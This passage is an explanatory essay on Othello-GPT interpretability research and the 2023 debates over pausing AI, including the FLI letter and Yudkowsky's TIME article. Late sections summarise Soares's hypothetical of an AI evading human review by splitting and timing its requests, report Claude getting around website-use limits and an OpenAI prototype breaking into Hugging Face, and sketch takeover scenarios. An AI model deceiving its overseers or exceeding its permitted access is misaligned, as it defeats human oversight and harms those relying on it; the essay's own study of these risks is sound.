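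Nanda began by looking for neurons with recognisable functions and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and the reverse colours when white was. In both cases, D1 held the opponent's disc ("theirs") and E2 held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"). He later found that the neuron also responded to C0 being empty. In his notation, these three squares lie on a diagonal, so the neuron was detecting a position in which a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

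The earlier probes had therefore looked for the wrong thing. Let r be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, then:

colour = r × s

| Disc | About to move | r | s | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
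| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If the network stores r along some direction, a linear probe that reads this direction cannot distinguish black discs from white ones, because r averages zero over all moves for both colours. Adding s does not help, because s also averages zero for both and no weighted sum of r and s can reproduce their product. A two-layer probe can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that the original non-linear probe did this. The linear probe could still recognise empty squares, which helps explain why its accuracy was about 80 percent.

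Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate in the middle part of the game, the only part he used. The two probes' directions were nearly opposite, and the probe for black's turns worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped the labels.

To intervene, he took the activations after layer 4, measured how far they pointed in one square's mine-or-theirs direction, and reversed the sign of that number. The network then predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc were flipped. This change to one number replaced the repeated adjustments of the original method.

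Nanda considered the interventions the weakest part of the work. He did most of the project in about 20 hours over a weekend and showed a handful of cases, though he said these were the first he tried. Some needed the reversed number scaled up, and one worked properly only at layer 3. Newly legal moves also tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. The network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so tends to make it store spare copies of information. An edit to one direction at one layer may miss some of those copies.

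The result was a real test of the linear representation hypothesis, because the representation could have turned out to be non-linear. Nanda later learned that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that a linear representation would explain the non-linear probe's success, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original experimenters, had expected a truly non-linear one.

Two companion posts followed the main one. The post on future work proposed using the board as a checkpoint in the middle of the network, so that researchers could study how early layers compute it separately from how later layers use it. It also recommended Othello-GPT for studying individual neurons, since the network is simpler than an LLM but complicated enough to be surprising. The other post described the weekend's research as it happened, including confusing intermediate results and the reasons for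 each decision, and gave advice on working quickly.

### What the follow-up measured

Nanda then worked with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg to test the finding systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They tried the probes on 1,000 new games. The linear probe for black, white and empty never got above 75 percent accuracy, while the non-linear one reached 98.7 percent. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6 percent.

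They also repeated the intervention on 1,000 positions, this time adding the relevant direction at several layers. The network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 with no edit. The edit worked only when it covered enough layers. Testing this many positions addressed the main weakness of Nanda's post, which was its reliance on selected cases.

The network also represented which discs the latest move had flipped, and it used this information too. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

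The network's representation of the board did not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler shortcuts might be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 for no edit, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

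### A board made of local rules

In 2024 researchers in a training programme under Nanda investigated how the network computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron applied this rule: if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, because discs that the last player has just captured belong to the opponent of the player about to move. But it also fires when no capture has happened, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The neuron did not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

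The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and for about 75 percent of them, a single neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so no single neuron mattered much. The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact general procedure.

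The probes and edits show that the network computes the board and uses it, and the local rules describe how it does the computation. Some readers took these rules as evidence against a world model, but a person could also keep an accurate map by following many special cases. The finding matters more for reliability, because special cases can fail in unusual positions where a general rule would not.

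The network may not have a much neater method available. A person would update the board after every move, but a network of this type processes all the positions in parallel through the same eight layers. By the time it has finished the board for one move, it is too late to use that board to work out the next, as a commenter on the 2024 work pointed out, so the network has to combine partial guesses.

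*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines terms that separate these issues. A network has a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of the world from its activations. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input, "emergent" if none can read it from the output, and "causal" if changing it changes the output as predicted. Othello-GPT can meet these conditions while also relying on what the paper calls brittle heuristics. The definitions cover only the current state, not whether the network can simulate what would happen after a move.

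Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the "learned" condition more strictly than the original experiments had. His baseline used which player had placed each disc but ignored all flips, and it still classified 80 percent of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for black and white did worse, at 74 percent. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the baseline got 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent. Garg calculated that this probe recovered 92 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline, so the network must represent the effects of flips as well as the placement of discs. Nanda's change of labels therefore looks even more important, since the old linear score was no evidence that the network represented a board.

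### Does the network use the board for anything else?

A representation could guide legal moves without helping on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on five types of network trained to predict Othello moves. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on a few labelled games. If a network uses the board to generalise, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers when the boards differ. The researchers repeated this with many sets of labels and scored both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect.

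The transformer, the type of network used for Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board itself, the incorrect boards they produced often still had exactly the right legal moves. The networks recovered "enough of" the board to do what they had been trained to do.

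This result is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of Othello-GPT, but it doesn't contradict the interventions, which concern what the network does on its original task. The test also doesn't show why the networks failed. Their activations carry information about both the board and the history of moves, and a network can use either kind of information to fit a few random labels.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. But when asked for two moves in a row, the models made errors 2.8 to 6.2 percent of the time, and more than 20 percent of the time with games by human experts.

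Their main evidence for a shared board was that a simple mapping could line up one model's activations with another's, with similarity scores mostly between 70 and 97 percent. This seems like weaker evidence than the earlier probes, though they called it considerably stronger. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time. Models can also resemble each other because they all encode the list of moves, and the study included no interventions to show that they used a board.

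The type of game used for training also matters. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had an error rate of 9.4 percent at best on a network trained on expert games, compared with 1.7 percent on one trained on random games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a model trained on random games passed tests of whether its board was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches many strange positions where shortcuts that work in sensible games fail. But the expert data set was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, so strategy may not fully explain the difference.

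A commenter on Nanda's post gave an extreme example of how a model's goal affects what it needs to represent. If Othello had a button marked "win" that players could press on the first move, a perfect player would learn to press it and would learn nothing about the board.

### From a board game to language models

Othello-GPT shows that training a network only to predict the next token can produce an internal state that nobody labelled and that the network uses. This refutes the claim that such training can never yield more than surface statistics. It does not show which parts of the world an LLM represents. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and presents Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration of a general tendency in LLMs to develop world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiments justify saying that the network uses a representation of the board, but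 that a system can reason well with one representation and still lack the means to make another.

Nanda was cautious about the same step. Othello-GPT has far more capacity than its small world needs, whereas LLMs never have enough for everything in their training text. He estimated that the board takes up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, which makes sense when its only task is predicting legal moves. An LLM might have a world model for some subject as one mechanism among many, and a prompt could easily trigger a different one. The LLM's success or failure on a prompt would then not prove whether it has a world model.

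Researchers studying LLMs also have no equivalent of the rules of Othello, which provide a complete and certain record of the right answer. Garg applied his baseline test to several well-known claims about LLMs, with mixed results. Probes of Llama 2 for the locations of places around the world did much better than a baseline that used only the letters in the places' names. For places in New York City, the probes did no better than the baseline, probably because many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status were 94 to 98 percent accurate, but a simple classifier based on the text of the conversation did about as well, so it remains unclear whether the model represents these attributes at all.

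Persona vectors, used in later alignment research, also depend on finding useful directions in a model's activations. Othello-GPT gives some reason to expect such directions, but it shows how easily researchers can miss one by looking for the wrong property. They knew every rule of the game and still started by looking for black and white pieces. For deception or hidden aims, nobody has a list of the right properties to look for. This makes Hubinger's proposal to test whether developers understand their models harder to carry out, since a probe may find nothing only because its designers chose the wrong labels.

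## The pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article

On the day Nanda published his Othello experiment, LessWrong readers were arguing about whether AI companies should stop and let safety research catch up. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to begin immediately, include every key developer and be verifiable. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

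During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. Other AI research could continue.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold, but gave no figure.

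### Who signed, and why

The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI had put it under embargo. Someone shared it on social media early, and it reached LessWrong and the press on 28 and 29 March, before FLI was ready to check signatures. The list soon included false signatures for Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. A LessWrong user who had helped run an earlier petition, where they read every name before adding it, estimated that similar checks would have delayed listing the prominent signatories by 6 to 48 hours.

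Business Insider reported an early count of 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Within days, the Future of Life Institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and said the names then at the top of the list were genuine.

Even an accurate list of signatories would have shown only that these people were willing to support the call in public, and their reasons varied. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom FLI had consulted on the text, wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but that unexpectedly fast progress had changed his mind. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, was puzzled by signatories who still ridiculed GPT's abilities. Others suspected Musk of wanting to slow a competitor. Will Aldred, who signed the letter himself, thought this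 explained about 20 percent of why the letter existed, in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), the link post's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aldred later added that Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March.

Being cited in the letter did not imply agreement with it either. Its first reference was to a paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, who denies in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that anyone has developed or is developing a "digital mind".

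### Was six months worth asking for?

FLI argued that a pause would give labs time to agree on safety rules. On the Effective Altruism Forum, aqwalnut objected that six months was arbitrary and that the letter never explained which dangers a model larger than GPT-4 would create. PeterMcCluskey guessed that the figure reflected how long the leading companies might be willing to comply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, defended six months on similar grounds, arguing that six weeks would achieve nothing and that nobody would agree to six years.

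A LessWrong commenter would not publicly promise that experts could find adequate protocols in six months, because he did not believe any existed. Someone pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months, so a signatory could favour a much longer pause. The commenter accepted the correction but still refused to sign, mainly because he did not trust governments to use new powers well.

Mowshowitz supported the letter but expected the pause itself to do very little. Labs could keep collecting data, fine-tuning models and building products, then train GPT-5 six months later with better methods. He valued the pause as practice in coordinating. Companies often fail to coordinate because each doubts that the others will, and an early agreement, even one not yet strictly necessary, would make a later one more believable. This is a better argument than the letter's own, but it works only if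 the labs comply, because they get no practice from ignoring the letter.

Supporters also wanted a public signal. Chris Leong thought the letter would widen the range of policies people could respectably discuss. He also thought it was a mistake to wait for a perfectly timed letter, because it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice. MaxRa was wary of spending reputation on a proposal that might not be well thought through, and expected more political will once AI's economic effects became obvious. Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that a false alarm would weaken later ones. Pato answered that by the time the danger was obvious, more people would have a stake in continuing and there would be less time to stop.

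The pause would also be hard to enforce. One LessWrong commenter called the request nonsensical because nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked, so nobody could tell whether another system was more powerful. A limit on computation would avoid most of that problem, but an alignment researcher on the site expected labs that could not run larger training jobs to put more effort into getting better results from the same computing power. He thought such research was what would bring dangerous AI closer, so the pause might do harm. Mowshowitz still saw training as the best place to intervene, since it needs expensive, specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model.

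A LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI had a clear lead and at least took the risk of extinction seriously, so the pause would make it give up six months that it might later need for safety. The Future of Life Institute replied that competitors could not catch up in six months, and Mowshowitz added that if OpenAI could lose its lead that easily, the lead wasn't worth much.

Geoffrey Miller, who signed the letter, compared warnings about China to the American arguments for building the atomic bomb before Germany and the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union. He said neither rival had been close. The second example is weak, because the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb about three years after the United States did. JWS argued instead that an AI outside anyone's control would ruin China's plans too, so the Chinese government had its own reason to slow down.

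Even some supporters disliked the letter's standard that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". Mowshowitz thought this was close to a ban, and that the letter reached it by mixing job losses and propaganda with possible human extinction. Aaronson asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. Mowshowitz said the printing press should not have been stopped, and that he would resume training once the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

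### Yudkowsky's case for shutting it down

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He had founded LessWrong and had worked since 2001 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task. In *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI that is smarter than people, rather than AI that only matches them. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance when a system will become dangerous, so a lab might pass that point without noticing. Current methods produce enormous arrays of numbers that researchers cannot interpret, and nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Without that care, it could kill everyone without hating anyone, because it could use their atoms for something else. He compared a fight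 against it to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also thought it would not stay confined to computers for long, since laboratories will already make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email.

Yudkowsky argued that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. He also believed that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue without them, so he concluded that outsiders had to stop the race.

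| | FLI's letter | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | All AI labs | Everyone, including governments and militaries |
| What must stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and the large computer clusters used for them |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| Limit on computing power | None specified | A worldwide ceiling that falls as training methods improve |
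| Enforcement | A government moratorium if labs do not agree | Tracking of all AI chips sold, and airstrikes if necessary |

Yudkowsky's passage on airstrikes drew the most anger. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

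Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. Yudkowsky added a clarification on 31 March that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He argued that the allies should announce the policy well in advance so that no country would build a data centre thinking they were bluffing. He had also rejected the charge that he was advocating violence, saying that all laws and treaties ultimately depend on force and that lawful force differs from a private attack. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

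### The risk of war

jacquesthibs (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the strikes dominated much of the discussion. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended them as part of a treaty "with teeth". David Mathers objected that a treaty does not normally give its members the right to bomb countries that never joined. Daniel_Eth replied that a country openly building biological weapons might also face military action whether or not it had signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first.

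Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. JWS added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. But the commenter Jason pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore little guide to a strike on China or Russia, the kind of case for which Yudkowsky wanted the allies to accept a nuclear risk. Devin Kalish, who was broadly sympathetic, thought Yudkowsky should have said how many countries, and which ones, would have to agree before their threats counted as lawful enforcement.

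Many commenters' views of the plan depended on the probability of extinction. The user justsaying thought the plan made sense if that probability was above 99 percent but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20 percent. RobertM thought a response on roughly this scale could be right at 10 to 20 percent, and Bensinger said that even 15 percent should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war.

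The size of the risk cannot settle the matter, however, because the policy might remove only part of it. As justsaying also asked, how likely is a nuclear war if the United States bombs a Chinese data centre, and how much of the danger from AI would the policy prevent? Considering only these two dangers, the policy is worthwhile if:

fall in chance of extinction × harm of extinction > rise in chance of nuclear war × harm of nuclear war

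If the policy cut the chance of extinction from 15 percent to 10 but raised the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points, it would be worthwhile only if extinction were more than twice as bad as the war. Someone who counts all the future generations lost to extinction could easily accept that it is, but would still need a reason to trust the estimates of how much the policy would change each risk. The thread contains far more argument about how dangerous AI is than about either estimate.

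### Confidence and public opinion

The commenter titotal separately criticized Yudkowsky's near-certainty, calling it "absurdly high" and saying it rested on unproven assumptions, such as an AI building tiny factories from proteins it had ordered by email. RobertM answered that the argument did not depend on that story, since something smarter than any human would come up with a better plan than a human could describe. By this reasoning, the conclusion could hold even if any one example failed, which also makes it harder to test.

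An AI developer posting as TeddyW denied that people in the field believed they were about to kill everyone. Linch had never met anyone working on AGI who put the chance of that above 50 percent, but often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent. Surveys of AI researchers often gave single-digit percentages too. Many people close to the work therefore consider extinction a real possibility, which is a good reason to investigate it. We can't tell from these estimates which figure is right, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting the results of building superhuman AI.

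jacquesthibs expected the article to alienate people who sympathised with alignment research but wanted to use AI to improve the world. The commenter lilly sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. All four favoured slowing down or adding safeguards, although two found the article overwrought or a little over the top. Four friends of one forum user cannot represent *TIME*'s readers, but the test at least showed that a reader could dislike the tone and still accept much of the message. Within two days a reporter had raised the article at a White House press briefing, and jacquesthibs had begun to see how the attention might bring more money to alignment research.

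### How hard is alignment?

These disputes stem from a disagreement about how hard it is to align an AI. Risking war over a data centre is absurd if ordinary engineering will probably be enough, but a six-month pause is far too short if alignment needs decades of new science. Two posts from 21 March, eight days before the *TIME* article, gave opposing answers to the question of difficulty.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. He was answering a podcast in which Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a sphere, with humanity in one tiny part of it. Pope replied that the minds people can build fill very little of that space. Researchers had trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40, and had joined together parts of separately trained networks, which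 suggests that similar training produces similar results. Developers also train AI mostly on human writing, which should make it more like people.

Yudkowsky often argues from evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. By analogy, training might give an AI goals that its developers never intended. Pope considered the comparison almost worthless. He argued that evolution could shape only how people learn and what their brains find rewarding, and that early humans could not have learned to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Training adjusts an AI's thinking directly, and the AI will presumably have some idea of human values during the process. In his view, people come to like ice cream because eating it rewards them, so developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope admitted that this is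 not easy, because the learned systems that assign rewards can behave in ways their creators do not know about.

His argument gives reason to think an utterly alien mind is less likely, but later work on emergent misalignment suggests that a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe.

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI, argued that training an AI not to deceive people might stop working as the AI gets better at reasoning. He imagined an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that it automatically suppresses any thought about evading human review. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, but it cannot think about the fact that people are checking them. As it would with any stubborn problem, it translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections, and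 there it finds a solution. It waits for a certain weekday and sends about a dozen small requests first. This happens to avoid careful review, so the AI has deceived its operators even though no single step looked like deception.

Developers could not easily train away those steps, because reasoning well includes restating a problem and applying the solution to the original. Soares thinks the problem arises because deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI achieve its goals, and a better reasoner has more ways to discover and use that fact. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't advance, or understand the AI's thinking well enough to catch each new route to deception. Honest behaviour in a weaker model would be poor evidence that either approach had worked.

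Soares called the story fanciful. Mark Xu of ARC, commenting on a draft, wondered why such an AI would turn to an abstract network instead of something far more mundane. Xu also said that most people who hope to make AI honest want to train it to report its own thinking faithfully, not just punish lies. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major labs who seemed to think that punishing deception might be enough, and that an AI could understand its own thinking well without caring to report it.

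Neither post reported a new experiment, and nothing since has settled the question. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude got around limits on its use of real websites, so training had not stopped it from treating a restriction as an obstacle. But those cases do not test the central step in Soares's argument, in which a model that has truly learned not to deceive still ends up deceiving through steps that look innocent.

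### Later calls to stop

The labs did not pause, and no government made them. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's thesis is that if companies such as OpenAI succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics accuse of endangering the world, objected that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of the evidence readers would expect. Matthew Barnett had also criticised the pause letter in 2023.

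That autumn, FLI issued a statement against developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reported 50,000 signatures, including those of leading AI scientists. The statement named a clearer danger than the 2023 letter and set no arbitrary period, but it gave no way to recognise sufficient agreement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the range of political views among the statement's supporters and doubted that it would have more effect than earlier letters.

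By 2026 a conditional pause was part of OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and that several outside experts thought an internal research prototype might have reached it. The prototype had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had not confirmed that the prototype reached the threshold, but it had deactivated and encrypted it and barred researchers from using it.

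Senior staff at the labs also began to support having the ability to slow AI down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, among the signatories of a letter calling for that ability. OpenAI itself said that the world would need to control the pace of AI "at some point in the future". The 2023 letter had quoted a similar "at some point" statement from OpenAI and said that the point had come.

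In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Two months later Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their judgement deserves more weight than most of the 2023 signatures because they have worked with models that outsiders cannot test, but outsiders can also do little to check it. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.
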